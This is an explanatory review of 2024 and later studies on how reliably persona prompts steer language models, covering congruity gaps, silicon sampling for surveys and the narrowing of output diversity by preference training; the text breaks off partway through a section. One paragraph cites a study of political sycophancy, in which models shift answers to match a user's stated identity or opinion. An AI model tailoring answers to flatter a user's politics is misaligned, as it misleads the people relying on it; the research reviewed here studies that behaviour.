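# How reliably personas steer language models: the 2024 studies by Liu, Diab and Fried and by Hu and Collier

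## What persona steering is and how it can be tested

Persona steering means putting a short description of a person, called a persona, into a language model's prompt so that the model answers or writes from that person's point of view. Suppose the prompt describes a political liberal who believes that the United States should greatly increase the size of its military, and asks for a statement that this person would agree with and others would not. A faithful model argues for the larger military, and might write that democracies under attack need an ally with enough ships and soldiers to help them. A stereotyping model gives an answer based on the word "liberal", and might write that part of the Pentagon's budget should go to schools and clinics.

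The example comes from Liu, Diab and Fried's *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (2024). They call this persona incongruous because it pairs a group label with a stance (a position on one issue) that is less common in that group than in the contrasting group, here conservatives. A liberal who wants a smaller military is a congruous persona. Many real people also hold a view more typical of the other side. Liu and colleagues calculate from survey data that 44.5% of Americans who identify as liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most typical of the opposite camp.

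A group's stereotypical stance is the view that people most associate with it. This is distinct from the model's default, the answer it gives when the prompt contains no persona. For example, a model could write in favour of a larger military by default but against one when the prompt mentions a liberal.

### Why people prompt with personas

A developer who only wants a model to produce varied viewpoints on a question can prompt it with many personas, and it hardly matters whether each persona resembles a real person. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, accept persona prompting for this use but are much more cautious about using it to simulate people accurately.

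Accuracy matters in survey research because a researcher can write personas and have a model fill in the questionnaire for each of them instead of contacting people. Pew Research Center, the American polling organisation, notes that this practice is sometimes called "silicon sampling". Companies already sell the results. In March 2026 the news site Axios cited a figure on public trust in doctors and nurses from Aaru, a New York start-up which, the New Statesman (2026) reported, questions AI-generated personas instead of people. *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026) discusses the prospect of political campaigns using such personas in place of people in focus groups.

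In Pew's own tests, synthetic respondents known as digital twins estimated public opinion poorly, especially among Republicans and Black adults (Smith 2026, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*). Smith's companion piece, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), adds that synthetic respondents tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal. This looks much like the military example, repeated across a whole survey. Academic results are less uniform. In *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*, Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026) describe the earlier findings as mixed, with no clear pattern to the successes and failures.

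Personas are also used to label text. Developers of content filters, for instance, need people to rate comments for toxicity, and the raters disagree, often for good reasons. If a model could rate each comment as different readers would, it could supply that range of reactions without a new round of human rating. Hu and Collier's prompts for one toxicity dataset begin with a profile of a person, which gives their race, gender, age, education, politics, whether they are a parent, how important religion is to them and the kinds of website they use. The model is then shown the comment and asked how toxic "you personally" find it, with five answers to choose from. Each fact in such a profile is a persona variable, a term Hu and Collier use for attitudes, habits and experiences as well as demographics.

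### What came before

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) gave nine models multiple-choice survey questions and compared the probabilities each model assigned to the possible answers with the answers of 60 American demographic groups. They also tried to steer the models towards 22 groups by showing an earlier survey answer that revealed the group, adding a free-text answer to a biographical question, or telling the model to pretend to be a member. Most models moved somewhat closer to the target group, but models that had represented some groups better than others still did. Santurkar and colleagues left open whether results from multiple-choice questions carry over to free writing.

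Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, studied free writing and measured how far simulated people turn into caricatures. They define a caricature as text that both individuates, meaning that a classifier can tell it apart from what the model writes for an unspecified "person", and exaggerates. They measure exaggeration on a scale where 0 is the ordinary reply to the topic and 1 is what the model writes for the persona when the prompt gives no topic. Individuation alone is not a fault, since groups differ on some subjects. In one example, GPT-4 wrote about computers and electronics when it answered as "a person", and about identity and activism when it answered the same prompt as a nonbinary person.

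### Two papers and two questions

Both papers appeared at the 2024 annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), held in Bangkok in August. Liu and colleagues, all at Carnegie Mellon University, published in *Findings of ACL 2024*, a companion volume to the main proceedings. Hu and Collier, at the University of Cambridge, had a long paper in the main conference.

The two studies measure different things. Liu and colleagues put the answer in the prompt. For example, the persona states that a liberal wants a larger military, and the test is whether the model's statement supports a larger military. Hu and Collier's prompt gives facts about a real person without including the answer. The model guesses how that person rated a text or answered a survey question, and the researchers check the guess against the person's recorded answer.

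A failure therefore means something different in each study. If the prompt specifies support for a larger military and the model's response supports a smaller one, the model has failed, because the prompt contained everything it needed. If the model is given someone's age, race and politics and misjudges how offensive that person found a tweet, it may have used the facts poorly, or the facts may not have been enough to predict the answer. Hu and Collier try to separate these explanations by first measuring how well the facts predict the answers without using a language model.

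Liu and colleagues found that models kept to the stated stance 9.7 percentage points less often for incongruous personas than for congruous ones. Hu and Collier found that persona variables account for under 10% of the variation in people's labels in most of the datasets they examined.

Predicting individuals' answers also differs from matching a group's overall split of opinion, the standard Santurkar and colleagues used. If 60% of a group approves of a policy, a model that answers "approve" at random 60% of the time matches the group's split perfectly, but it agrees with individual members only 52% of the time on average (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

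### Where the human answers come from

Liu and colleagues built their personas from the American Trends Panel, which Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel* describes as a standing group of roughly 10,000 US adults. Pew selects members at random, accepts no volunteers, and weights the answers so that the sample matches the population on known characteristics. The same people take survey after survey, and their demographic details are on file. A researcher can therefore count how many self-described liberals and how many conservatives want a larger military, and use the two counts to determine which persona is incongruous.

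Santurkar and colleagues turned 15 of the panel's polls into OpinionQA, a dataset of 1,498 multiple-choice questions. A typical poll had thousands of respondents. Liu and colleagues, who spell it OpinionsQA, took their stances from four of the polls: two on gender, one on race and one on political typology. The polls are all American, so a persona that counts as incongruous in this data might be ordinary in another country. Santurkar and colleagues also warn that the panel has had problems with social desirability bias, people's tendency to give answers that make them look good.

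Hu and Collier worked mainly with ten collections of labelled text, most of it from social media. Several people had rated each text for a quality such as toxicity, politeness or irony, and the collections list each person's rating separately, along with some facts about that person. For comparison, Hu and Collier used the 2012 edition of the American National Election Studies (ANES). According to the Center for Political Studies at the University of Michigan, where ANES began, the project has surveyed Americans before and after every presidential election since 1948. ANES says its questions cover social background, political values, views of candidates and groups, policy opinions and participation in politics.

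The election survey is a good contrast to the tweet ratings because everybody answers the same carefully worded questions. Part of the variation in tweet ratings comes from the tweets themselves, some of which are ambiguous. Hu and Collier describe their survey data as face-to-face, but they count 2,728 people after exclusions, while ANES lists only 2,054 face-to-face respondents for 2012. They presumably also included people from the separate ANES internet sample.

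### What R² measures

Hu and Collier report most of their results as R², or variance explained. This is the share of the variation in answers that a set of predictors accounts for, from 0 to 1.

R² = 1 − (squared error when guessing with the predictors) ÷ (squared error when guessing the overall average for everyone)

In an invented example, four readers rate a comment's toxicity at 1, 2, 4 and 5. The average is 3, and guessing 3 for everyone gives errors of 2, 1, 1 and 2, whose squares add up to 10. If the two younger readers gave the 1 and the 2, and the two older readers gave the 4 and the 5, guessing each age group's average (1.5 and 4.5) reduces the total squared error to 1. R² is then 1 − 1/10 = 0.9, which means age explains 90% of the variation in these ratings.

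If the younger two readers had instead given 1 and 4 and the older two 2 and 5, the group averages would be 2.5 and 3.5, the squared error would be 9, and R² would be 0.1. The older readers would still rate the comment a full point higher on average, a sizeable gap on a five-point scale, but knowing a reader's age would reduce the typical error only from about 1.6 points to 1.5. A low R² is therefore compatible with a real difference between groups, but it means that the difference is of little help in predicting any one person's answer.

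### How developers train models after pretraining

Pretraining teaches a model to continue text from the internet and other sources. Developers then train it further to follow instructions, and three methods matter for what follows:

- In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers to prompts.
- In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the language model then learns to write answers that this second model scores highly.
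- Direct preference optimization (DPO) also starts from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, but adjusts the language model on the pairs directly, without the second model.

Liu and colleagues compared versions of Meta's 2023 model Llama 2 that had gone through each kind of training, and also tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo. Hu and Collier used the same model families and added GPT-4.

Researchers already had reason to suspect that preference training affects whose views a model can express. The people who compare answers during training have opinions of their own, and a model that learns to give the preferred answer may stop giving the others. Santurkar and colleagues found that text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option in a survey question. Its answers resembled the most common view among liberals and moderates,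 with almost none of the disagreement that exists within those groups.

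## Experiments with personas whose traits do not usually go together

Each persona in Liu and colleagues' study combines a group with a stance, so they could keep the stance the same and change only the group. They used three pairs of groups: liberals and conservatives, Black and white people, and women and men. For each pair, they picked twenty stances on which the two groups differ. One political stance is a preference for a smaller government with fewer services.

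### How they chose the stances

The stances come from Pew questions with answers that run along a scale. If a question offers answers from "very bad" to "very good", the two ends of the scale become two opposing stances. For each stance, Liu and colleagues counted the share of each group that leaned towards that end, including people who gave a milder answer such as "bad". They ranked the stances by the difference between the paired groups, and dropped:

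- questions that Pew had put to only one of the groups
- stances that fewer than 25% or more than 75% of respondents agreed with, as too uncontroversial
- stances that fewer than 5% of a group agreed with, because a persona built on one would be very rare or close to self-contradictory
- stances that nearly repeated one already on the list

In symbols, a stance is congruous with group A and incongruous with group B when

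P(stance | A) > P(stance | B)

where P(stance | A) is the share of group A that holds the stance. The paper words this causally: belonging to the group "causes" a respondent to be more or less likely to take the stance. Survey shares cannot establish that. Liberals and conservatives also differ in age, religion and where they live, and any of these could lie behind a difference in opinion. The experiment needs only the association, so the wording does no damage to the results.

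A congruous stance can still be a minority view because the comparison is relative. If 40% of conservatives and 15% of liberals held some opinion, it would be congruous for a conservative even though most conservatives did not hold it. The personas can also be rarer than the 5% floor suggests, because the prompt states the most extreme position on the scale (the military should be "greatly increased"), while people with milder views also count toward the 5%.

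### How they generated and judged the statements

Each model received five prompts per stance. One gave the stance with no group label. The other four paired the stance with each of the two groups, once with the group first and once with the stance first, in case the order mattered. The model wrote 50 statements per prompt, or 250 per stance. Across 60 stances and seven models, this came to 105,000 statements.

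Every stance is therefore paired with both groups, which gives one congruous persona and one incongruous one. Some stances are harder to get a model to express, but a hard stance lowers the score for both personas, so it cannot by itself produce a gap between them.

The seven models were GPT-3.5-Turbo, two sizes of Llama 2-Chat (Meta's RLHF-trained version of Llama 2), and four versions of Tülu 2, which other researchers made by training Llama 2 with SFT or DPO. The Llama and Tülu models had either 7 billion or 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

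GPT-4 judged whether each statement was more likely to support the stance from the prompt or the opposing stance. The steerability score is the percentage of statements judged to support the prompt's stance. Liu and colleagues did not also use GPT-4 to write statements, because language models tend to favour their own text when they act as judges.

### The size of the gap

Averaged over the seven models, the steerability scores were:

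| Subject | No group label | Congruous persona | Incongruous persona | Gap (congruous minus incongruous) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 91.6 | 92.5 | 75.9 | 16.6 |
| Race | 89.3 | 89.1 | 81.2 | 7.9 |
| Gender | 83.8 | 82.8 | 78.1 | 4.7 |

The three gaps average 9.7 percentage points, which the paper reports as "9.7% less steerable". That is an 11% fall from the average congruous score of 88.1. The difference looks larger when measured by failures, since about 12 in 100 statements missed the requested stance for congruous personas and about 22 in 100 did for incongruous ones. In politics, failures more than tripled, from 7.5 to 24.1 in 100.

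Adding a matching group label, such as telling a model that a person who wants a smaller government is also a conservative, barely changed the scores. The average political score rose from 91.6 to 92.5, and the score on race and gender fell slightly. Nearly all of the gap between personas with matching and clashing labels comes from the effect of the clashing labels.

All seven models had a clear gap in politics, ranging from 9.1 points for the larger Tülu model trained with DPO to 26.2 for the smaller one trained with SFT. In the Tülu family, the 7-billion-parameter models had gaps more than twice as large as the 70-billion-parameter models. The gap was about the same for both sizes of Llama 2-Chat, at 14.7 points for the small model and 15.6 for the large one.

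GPT-3.5-Turbo is the odd case. It had practically no gap on race (1.3 points) and none on gender, where it did 0.6 points better with incongruous personas. In politics it followed the prompt essentially every time for congruous personas and only 83.5% of the time for incongruous ones. A model can evidently be very good at following a stated stance and still lose it when the label is "liberal" or "conservative". (GPT-3.5 also wrote the least varied statements, a cost that belongs with the effects of training.)

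The congruous and incongruous scores differed significantly at the 5% level in 101 of the 140 combinations of seven models and twenty political stances, so the result does not depend on a few unusual stances. Chance alone would produce about seven significant differences. In another 16 combinations, the scores differed by at least 5 points, but not significantly. The gap also tended to be larger for stances on which the two groups disagreed more, and the size of that human disagreement accounts for about a third of the variation in the gap (R² = 0.325).

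### Why a label might override a stance

Liu and colleagues hypothesise that the models overgeneralise from views that most members of a group share. A model given the group's name would then tend to write in favour of those views, even when the prompt asks for the opposite. The experiment did not examine the models' internals to test this.

The relation with divisiveness fits the hypothesis, since a label should have a stronger effect where it says more about a person's opinion. The finding that matching labels did not help fits less well. If "conservative" moves a model towards conservative stances, it should help when the requested stance is conservative, and most of the models had room to improve. One possible explanation is that the failures without a label are mostly vague or off-topic statements, which a label would not fix. The smallest SFT model does behave as the hypothesis predicts.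 Matching labels raised its scores on all three subjects (by 3.8 points in politics), and clashing labels lowered its political score by 22.4 points, the second-largest drop among the seven models.

Liu, Diab and Fried also measured caricature, using a version of Cheng, Piccardi and Yang's method. Incongruous personas produced less exaggerated statements, with an average score of 0.114 against 0.146 for congruous personas, and a classifier could still tell their statements apart from statements written without a group label. This agrees with Cheng and colleagues' advice to describe simulated people in more than one dimension.

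Personas with clashing traits produced more stereotyped stances but less stereotyped language, partly because of how Liu and colleagues measured caricature. They scored only statements that GPT-4 had judged to support the requested stance, which excluded cases where a model ignored the prompt and voiced the stereotypical stance. The lower score therefore means that when a model does write as a liberal who wants a larger military, it relies less on stock liberal phrases. It is not evidence that clashing traits reduce stereotyping overall.

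### How much weight the result can bear

These results depend on GPT-4's verdicts, so Liu and colleagues had people label 1,200 of the statements, 100 for each of twelve stances, with three sets of labels per stance. GPT-4's verdicts matched the human labels closely, with an F1 score of 96.3% and a Cohen's kappa of 0.808. F1 combines the share of GPT-4's "supports" verdicts that are right with the share of truly supporting statements that it finds. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

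Kappa is more informative than F1 here. If 85% of statements support the requested stance, a judge that always answered "supports" would reach an F1 of about 92%.

The human labels are unreliable for some stances, with kappa between pairs of annotators ranging from 0.06 to 0.59. The low values are partly an artefact, because kappa drops when nearly all the statements fall on one side. Consistent with this, agreement was lowest on statements by GPT-3.5, the model that followed its personas most closely. But some statements were also ambiguous. One supported citizenship for undocumented immigrants provided that they passed a rigorous background check and paid a significant fine. GPT-4 classified it as support for a path to citizenship, while annotators thought it more likely to come from someone who wanted stronger enforcement.

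Such two-sided statements may well be more common for incongruous personas, since a model could produce text that fits both the label and the stance. The validation provides little evidence about them because Liu and colleagues excluded statements marked as ambiguous. They also excluded all statements by the two SFT models, which sometimes went off topic. One of those two models had the largest political gap of all.

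GPT-4's judgments could also have inflated the gap because models often name the persona in the statement itself ("As a politically conservative individual ..."). Liu and colleagues removed these phrases before testing whether a classifier could tell the groups apart, but do not describe doing so before GPT-4 judged the stances. If GPT-4 has the same stereotypes as the model that wrote the statement, it might be more likely to read anything that opens this way as conservative. This is unlikely to explain all 16.6 points, given GPT-4's agreement with people, but it could explain a few.

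The paper's error margins are narrow, less than a point either way for the averages. They match what one gets by treating every statement as an independent draw. But the twenty political stances come from only ten survey questions, and ten other questions might have given a noticeably different gap.

The most important missing comparison is with people. Nobody asked human writers to produce a statement as a liberal who wants a larger military, so we don't know whether they would have scored 99 or 85, or how far the models fall short of a competent human. The models could usually argue for the stance when they were given no label, so the drop in their scores is still informative about the models.

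The experiment is also limited to issues defined as having two sides, to American groups and data, and to models from 2023. Each test covers a single statement, so a failure means one statement with the wrong stance. The experiment did not test whether a model that starts with the right stance would lose it over a long conversation.

### What later experiments add

Nobody appears to have rerun the 2024 test on models from 2025 or 2026. Several research groups have run similar experiments, but with important differences.

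Chu, Pong and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement*, tried to fix this problem through training. Their method, QuirkyMind, leaves the language model's weights frozen and trains small additions to it. An encoder condenses the description of a person into a summary, which the model receives alongside the text. Training then uses the person's survey answers one at a time. For each question, it moves the model's internal state towards the answer the person gave and away from the other options, and teaches the model to state that answer. A final round of training adapts the model to the specific task.

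The personas are real respondents from Pew's panel, described by ideology, income and economic situation, and the main task is to predict their multiple-choice answers. This is closer to Hu and Collier's question than to Liu, Diab and Fried's test, because the prompt does not contain the answer. Three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters got 27–29% of answers right from the prompt alone and 38–41% after training. These scores are low, given that the sample questions Chu and colleagues print have four options, counting "Refused", so blind guessing would get about 25%.

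They also split the results by congruity, but define it differently. They call an answer incongruous if it differs from the most common answer in the person's group. By that definition, 61% of their cases are incongruous.

| Model | Congruous, before | Congruous, after | Incongruous, before | Incongruous, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.6% | 35.4% | 28.4% | 33.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 29.3% | 39.8% | 27.8% | 36.5% |
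| Mistral 8B | 28.5% | 40.6% | 26.8% | 38.2% |

Training helped with atypical answers, but it helped more with typical ones, so the gap between them grew in all three models. These figures do not support presenting the method as a cure for stereotyped defaults, as Chu and colleagues do. Llama's overall accuracy after training is also given as 40.7%, higher than its score on either half of the data, which is impossible if the halves make up the whole. The error seems to come from the politics scores, which are 48.4% overall but 17.9% and 12.3% in the two halves. The Llama results are best set aside until someone explains this discrepancy.

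Nyachhyon, Khatiwada and Timilsina (2026) tested much stronger models in *NepPlural*. They had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT 5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.6 Flash write comments about emigration from Nepal as six personas. Each persona had four specified traits: a position on migration, a main motive, a value orientation (towards family, nation or self) and a mood. Three native speakers labelled the 108 comments without knowing which persona or model had been used. The comments matched the requested position 59% of the time, the value orientation 69%, the motive 75% and the mood 77%. Only 33% of comments matched all four traits.

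The models tested by Nyachhyon and colleagues matched all four traits somewhat more often than their single-trait scores would predict. If errors on the four traits were unrelated, all four would match about 24% of the time (0.593 × 0.750 × 0.694 × 0.769). The study's conclusion that the models can adopt single traits but struggle to combine them therefore seems too strong. The labels are also noisy, so some of the mismatches probably come from the readers. When native speakers labelled real comments that expressed a view on migration, their kappa was only 0.42.

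The same experiment found no congruence gap, but it counted personas as "congruent" if they were close to Western defaults, meaning individualist, economically motivated and emotionally detached. The contrasting personas were collectivist, with motives such as patriotism or family duty. Neither kind combines a group label with a view that is unusual in that group, so the experiment is not a replication of the 2024 result. It was also small. Models matched the value orientation 1.9 points less often for the Western-style personas, with a 95% interval from 20.4 points less to 16.7 points more. That interval just includes a gap as large as the political one found in 2024.

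Other researchers have studied how models represent their users, where what a user states can also conflict with a stereotype. In *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025), simulated users stated their gender and then chatted about food or hobbies stereotypically linked to a different gender. Classifiers trained on the internal states of Llama 3.1 8B then predicted the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) gave thirteen models a user's political identity, a stated opinion, or both, including pairs that conflict. Some models changed their answers more in response to the opinion, and others more in response to the identity. If the same holds for personas that a model plays, the congruity gap should vary considerably between models, as it did in 2024.

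An explicit clash between traits can also make a model more careful. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) tested how often twelve models drew stereotyped or invented conclusions about a user. The rate was 44.8% for users who fit the stereotypes of their group and 37.0% for users who defied them, and every model showed a difference in the same direction. Liu and colleagues similarly found lower exaggeration scores for incongruous personas.

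How models handle traits that the prompt doesn't specify bears more directly on the overgeneralisation hypothesis. *Are Economists Always More Introverted?* (2025) reports that models with an assigned persona are more consistent on traits the persona specifies, and often on traits that fit its stereotype. When a trait is unspecified and no stereotype applies, they tend to revert to a default persona.

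Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, measured how strongly models fill such gaps from a party label. They gave three 2026 models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real American survey respondents and had the models answer the same questions. Party accounted for 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in the models' answers as in the people's. GPT-6.1-Sol, the strongest of the three, had the highest figure, but it answered all of a persona's questions in one go, which may have made its answers more uniform. Telling the models that real people often hold mixed views did not fix the pattern.

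These prompts never stated a view that clashed with the party, so GPT-6.1-Sol might still faithfully play a liberal who argues for a larger military if told to. But this model from late 2026 still infers too much from a group label, the tendency that Liu and colleagues blamed for the 2024 failures.

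## How training changes which views a model can voice, and how varied they are

Six of the seven models Liu and colleagues tested are versions of Llama 2 that developers trained further in different ways. When the prompt gave a stance but no group label, the two SFT models supported that stance in 81.1% of their statements, the two DPO models in 87.8%, and the two RLHF models (both sizes of Llama 2-Chat) in 90.3%. Liu and colleagues attribute the rise to generally better instruction-following.

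Better instruction-following did little to narrow the gap between congruous and incongruous personas. Averaged over politics, race and gender, the SFT models scored 10.7 points lower with incongruous personas than with congruous ones, the DPO models 10.6 points lower and the RLHF models 10.0 points lower. The DPO and RLHF models, which had preference training, scored higher than the SFT models with both kinds of persona, by similar amounts.

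### Which stances gained most

An appendix to the paper breaks the scores down by stance. Four of the opposing pairs are:

| Stance in the prompt | SFT | DPO | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal same-sex marriage is very good for society | 71.6 | 74.4 | 87.0 |
| Legal same-sex marriage is very bad for society | 76.8 | 81.6 | 76.8 |
| Undocumented immigrants should have a path to citizenship | 82.0 | 88.4 | 92.2 |
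| Border security and enforcement should come first | 84.0 | 88.4 | 79.8 |
| The military should be greatly reduced | 85.4 | 92.6 | 94.2 |
| The military should be greatly increased | 87.2 | 90.4 | 96.0 |
| Higher standards for women candidates are a major reason few women hold high office | 72.8 | 80.0 | 84.6 |
| Higher standards for women candidates are not a reason | 57.8 | 56.8 | 50.2 |

The appendix describes these figures as covering only prompts without a group label, but that appears to be a mistake. The RLHF models' political scores there average 87.6, which matches their results for all five prompts combined, while their average without a label was 93.6. Opposing stances are still comparable because every stance appears equally often with both groups.

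Both military stances did better under RLHF than under SFT. On same-sex marriage and immigration, only the liberal stance improved. Each figure is based on about 500 statements, so the drop on border enforcement could be due to chance, but the ten-point rise on a path to citizenship is too large to be explained that way.

Across nine of the ten political pairs, liberal stances averaged 78.7 for the SFT models, 84.3 for DPO and 89.2 for RLHF. Conservative stances averaged 82.8, 86.7 and 86.7. (The tenth pair is unusable because the appendix gives one of its stances the same figures as an unrelated stance about women in leadership.) The SFT models were better at conservative stances, and the RLHF models were slightly better at liberal ones. On average, the RLHF models argued for conservative positions as well as the DPO models did, and better than the SFT models.

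Liu and colleagues report a similar skew towards stances associated with women. The last pair in the table is the clearest case. When told that higher standards were not a reason, the RLHF models argued for the wrong side in half of their statements. But the pattern has exceptions. The stance that racial issues get too little attention scored 65.2 for SFT and 62.4 for RLHF, while the stance that they get too much stayed at 88 to 89.

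The reward model, which scores answers during RLHF, may be one source of this unevenness. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) tested several reward models on OpinionQA and a dataset of stereotypes. The models appeared to stereotype some groups, and most matched a group's opinions better when they were not instructed to answer as a member of that group. Training on such scores could plausibly make a language model better at voicing some views than others, but nobody has traced Llama 2-Chat's skew to its reward model.

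### Higher scores came with less varied statements

Liu and colleagues also measured how much a model's statements for the same prompt differed from one another. They counted only statements that supported the requested stance, and used two measures:

- For semantic diversity, a program converts each statement into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The score is the average cosine distance between all pairs of statements, so near-identical statements score close to 0.
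- For entailment diversity, a language model trained on logical relations between sentences reads each pair. The score is its probability that the first statement contradicts the second, minus its probability that the first entails the second. It runs from −1 to 1, and a set of paraphrases would score close to −1.

| Model | Training | Semantic diversity | Entailment diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
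| Tülu 2 70B | SFT | 0.535 | 0.055 |
| Tülu 2 7B | SFT | 0.522 | 0.046 |
| Tülu 2 70B | DPO | 0.478 | 0.044 |
| Tülu 2 7B | DPO | 0.431 | −0.010 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | RLHF | 0.415 | −0.052 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | RLHF | 0.353 | −0.094 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | not compared by method | 0.186 | −0.450 |

Semantic diversity is 22% lower for RLHF than for SFT among the 70-billion-parameter models (0.415 versus 0.535) and 32% lower among the small ones (0.353 versus 0.522). The DPO models are in between, 11% and 17% below SFT. The paper's headline figure is a decrease of "up to 58.2%", but Liu and colleagues don't say what they are comparing. GPT-3.5-Turbo is 65% below the larger SFT model and 55% below the larger RLHF model, Llama 2-Chat.

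A model can score high on steerability and low on diversity because steerability is measured one statement at a time. If a model answers fifty prompts for statements supporting a larger military with fifty versions of "we need a strong military to keep America safe", it scores 100% on steerability and almost nothing on diversity. GPT-3.5-Turbo, the most steerable and least varied of the seven models, came close to this. Such a model would suit someone who wants one statement of a given view, but not someone who wants to know the range of reasons people have for it.

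Some of the variety in the SFT models' statements may be worthless. Those models sometimes drifted off topic, and a rambling statement would raise the diversity score if GPT-4 still counted it as supportive. Nobody measured how much real people's statements vary, so the table doesn't show which model comes closest to matching them.

### Whether the training method is responsible

The main weakness of this comparison is that Llama 2-Chat and the Tülu models had different training data. Any difference between RLHF and the other two methods could come from the data, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. The comparison between SFT and DPO is cleaner because the DPO versions of Tülu are the SFT versions with a further round of training. It shows the same trends, but milder, with DPO giving higher steerability, lower semantic diversity and a small tilt towards liberal stances.

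The mathematics of RLHF gives a reason to expect some narrowing. Besides rewarding high-scoring answers, RLHF usually penalises a model for moving away from its starting point. The optimal model under that objective multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(reward/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose a model starts out using two arguments equally often, and the reward model mildly prefers the first, scoring it one point higher. With β = 0.5, the first argument becomes e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as the second, so it appears 88% of the time and the second falls from 50% to 12%. The review *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) calls this narrowing "preference collapse" and notes that stronger optimisation can amplify majority views in the same way.

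Later experiments suggest that the training data matter too. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed two lines of models, Think and Instruct, through the same stages of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. Think lost most of its diversity during SFT, and Instruct during DPO. According to the study, this is because the effect of SFT depends on how broad its training examples are. DPO slightly raised diversity on a few maths and coding tasks. Liu and colleagues' ranking, in which SFT models are the most varied and RLHF models the least, is therefore unlikely to hold for every model.

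*Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) compared models trained with DPO and with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, each with preferences from either people or a GPT model. Neither method reliably improved the simulation of different countries' values. Under both methods, human preferences preserved accuracy better than GPT's, which again suggests that the choice of data matters.

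*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) deliberately trained models towards one side of a question. Its RLHF runs on a given topic used the same questions, prompts and answer options, and differed only in the reward model. After this training, the models were harder to steer towards other perspectives through the prompt.

### Stereotypes and defaults

When a model told to speak as a liberal who wants a larger military argues for a smaller one, it might be reproducing a stereotype of liberals or giving the answer it would give without a persona. Liu and colleagues tested whether these default answers predict steerability by giving each model the original multiple-choice Pew questions with no persona. The side a model chose was also the side it was easier to steer towards 51.5% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Across all models and stances, the probability of choosing an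 answer explained 1.8% of the variation in steerability (R² = 0.018).

The study therefore does not show models returning to their own opinions. A default view also could not produce the congruity gap by itself, because the study paired each stance with both groups. However, a model's choice between listed options in the multiple-choice test may differ from what it would write unprompted on the same subject, which Liu and colleagues did not measure.

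Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, gave models' default answers a larger role. They tested six models on 32 dimensions of personality, politics, ethics and risk. For each dimension, they put statements typical of one end into the system prompt (the standing instructions given before a conversation) and asked whether the model would say other statements on the same dimension. They measured how far the answers moved from the model's unprompted answers, as a share of the whole scale. With one statement in the prompt, Llama 3 8B moved by an average of 0.22 towards the positive end and 0.56 towards the negative end.

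Miehling and colleagues concluded that models are hard to steer in some directions. Their index can exaggerate this because it doesn't account for how far a model's answers can move in each direction. If a model already gives agreeable answers 80% of the time, a prompt can raise that by at most 20 percentage points but lower it by up to 80. The finding is also compatible with Liu and colleagues' result, because Liu's prompts stated the exact position to defend, while Miehling's models had to infer a whole disposition from a sentence or two. A model's defaults influence its answers more when the prompt leaves more unsaid.

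A newer study, *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026), separates defaults from combinations of traits more clearly. It gave eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models the Political Compass, a 62-statement questionnaire that scores people as left or right on economics and libertarian or authoritarian on social questions. Each persona was tested with 300 combinations of language, wording and answer format at each of three levels of numerical precision. Larger models were easier to steer. On the economic scale, which runs from −10 to 10, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma scored −2.7 by default, −7.4 as a Marxist and +6.9 as a supporter of laissez-faire. The smallest Gemma stayed near zero whatever the persona, because its answers were almost unrelated to the statements.

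The authoritarian-left persona was the hardest for the models to play. Leaving out the smallest model, 74% of its economic answers were on the left, as requested, but only 48% of its social answers were authoritarian. The persona still made all seven models' social answers more authoritarian than their defaults, although Debevc and colleagues describe the result as at or slightly below chance and as a failure to move most models in the requested direction. By the study's own figures, about 37% of social answers were authoritarian with no persona, and the share rose much further, to 67%, when the models played the authoritarian right.

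The models could evidently give authoritarian answers, but gave fewer of them when the persona was also left-wing. That looks more like the congruity gap than a default that the persona couldn't override. Refusals don't explain the result, since a search found refusal phrases in only 0.04% of the explanations the models wrote for these social answers. The questionnaire may partly explain it. Agreeing with a statement of racial superiority counts as authoritarian, and the largest Gemma model rejected that statement, citing socialist equality, as many authoritarian socialists would have done. Debevc and colleagues did not establish the cause.

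### Predicting divided opinion

The persona experiments by Liu and colleagues, Miehling and colleagues and Debevc and colleagues all used models that developers had already trained to be assistants. Seeing what that training changes requires comparing these models with the pretrained models they came from. *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) makes this kind of comparison as part of a larger test of 45 models on 20 datasets of human answers, covering surveys, moral dilemmas and economic choices. Hu and Collier both worked on it, but the models had to predict how a group's answers divide, rather than what one person said, as in their 2024 study.

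The score compares a model's error with that of a guess that gives every option the same probability:

score = 100 × (1 − model's error ÷ error of the equal guess)

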